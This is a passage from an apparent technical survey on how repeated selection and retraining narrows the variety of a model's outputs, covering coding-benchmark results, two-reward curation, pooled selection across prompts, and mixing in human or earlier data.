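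| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Change in pass@100, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% to 73.5% | 85.1% to 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% to 64.8% | 74.9% to 87.4% | +1.8 points |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% to 29.3% | 50.7% to 63.2% | −3.4 points |

Working programs also became more varied in structure. The average distance between their syntax trees, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05–0.07 to 0.26–0.31. In a separate test, the gains in coverage held on problems held out of training. Models whose programs varied least at the start tended to gain the most.

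Training on a model's own unselected answers, as in the control, should in theory leave its distribution unchanged, and coverage did change little. Training on a model's own output therefore does not by itself explain large losses of variety.

Neither group repeated the cycle, and Fithian and colleagues state that their single round does not establish stability under repeated self-training. Both groups also measured coverage with a program checker. Picking a working program with a reward model would be harder on DS-1000 after training than before, because more problems have a working program among 100 attempts but a smaller share of the programs work.

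Developers can train the model for use with best-of-n, as in Compute Aligned Training, instead of repeating the cycle of selection and retraining. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this allows varied answers.

### Selecting with two opposed rewards

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on answers selected by one fixed reward raises the average reward until its variance vanishes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that two rewards can prevent this. They introduced the idea as "polarized curation" in an earlier workshop paper, *Embrace the Diversity*. For each selection, the software uses reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise, and picks among the candidates with probabilities proportional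 to $e^{r}$. With many candidates, one round multiplies the probability of an answer $y$ by

$$\frac{q}{A_1}\,e^{r_1(y)} + \frac{1-q}{A_2}\,e^{r_2(y)}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the averages of $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$ over the model's current answers.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are detailed and 20% are brief. One reward scores detailed answers 2 and brief ones 0, and another does the reverse. If the model is repeatedly retrained on answers selected using only the first reward, the detailed share rises to 97% after one round and 99.5% after two. If each reward is used to select half the training answers in every round, the detailed share falls to 66%, 57% and 53% over the first three rounds and eventually settles at 50%.

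The final share of each kind of answer can differ from the share of selections made with the reward that favors it. If the first reward is used for 70% of the selections, detailed answers settle at 76%, because selecting with that reward sometimes yields a brief answer and selecting with the other sometimes yields a detailed one. If either reward is used for fewer than about 12% of the selections, the kind of answer it favors disappears. Falahati and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind and show that the shares approach $q$ as the two rewards become more sharply opposed.

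Their result also assumes that no compromise answer scores too highly with both rewards. In the example, medium-length answers disappear if they score 1 with both rewards, but if they score 1.5 with both, they replace both the detailed and the brief answers. Using two rewards also preserves variety only between the two favoured kinds of answer, and variety within each kind can still shrink. The evidence comes from proofs and from experiments on artificial data and images, so the method's value for language models is still unclear.

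### Keeping the best answers across all prompts

Repeated selection can remove prompts as well as answers. Best-of-n keeps one answer to every prompt, but a developer who pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the top 30% may keep four answers to one prompt and none to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested pooled selection on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four answers that people had rated from 0 to 4.

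Training on preference pairs does not fix the general level of each prompt's scores, but differences in level between prompts still carried real information about which prompts had good answers. Subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six open reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Without the subtraction, the average rating was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

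High accuracy within prompts did not guarantee good selection across them. In a training experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a version that also learned each prompt's average rating ranked 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.1% for a version that did not. But the answers the first version selected were rated 0.12 points higher on average.

These results weaken one objection to pooled selection, that scores for different prompts are not comparable, but they do not address the loss of prompts. Raw scores favoured prompts whose answers were already good, and the subtraction moved 28 to 91 of the 454 places to the third of prompts with the worst answers. A pipeline that repeats pooled selection could keep training the model on what it does well and rarely on what it does badly. *Poolwise* measured ratings after a single selection and trained no language model on the result,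 so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Adding human data or earlier data

Mixing in data that selection has not touched puts a floor under rare kinds of answer. Suppose 10% of human solutions use a certain method, and selection halves its share every round. Without human data, the share falls to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. If human solutions make up a fifth of each training set, it falls to 6%, 4.4% and 3.8%, and levels off at 3.3%. In general, with a human share $h$, an original frequency $x_0$ and a factor $m$ by which selection multiplies the frequency, it levels off at

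$$\frac{h\,x_0}{1-(1-h)\,m}$$

The drawback of mixing in human data is that it brings back ordinary answers that selection would have removed. But according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), earlier work found that mixing in real data keeps a model close to that data while its expected reward still rises above the starting level.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it. If each round adds an equal amount of selected data to everything before it, the method's share in the example falls from 10% to 7.5% and then to 6.3%, instead of to 5% and then 2.5%. The share keeps falling because the original data becomes a smaller part of the total. Fithian and colleagues point to the same distinction in earlier research, where the damage from repeated training on synthetic text depended on whether new data replaced the old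 data or was added to it.

Unlike the model's own earlier answers, human data can also supply methods that the model has never used. Earlier answers are cheaper and preserve whatever variety the first model had, so they are most useful when a developer saves them before that variety starts to shrink.
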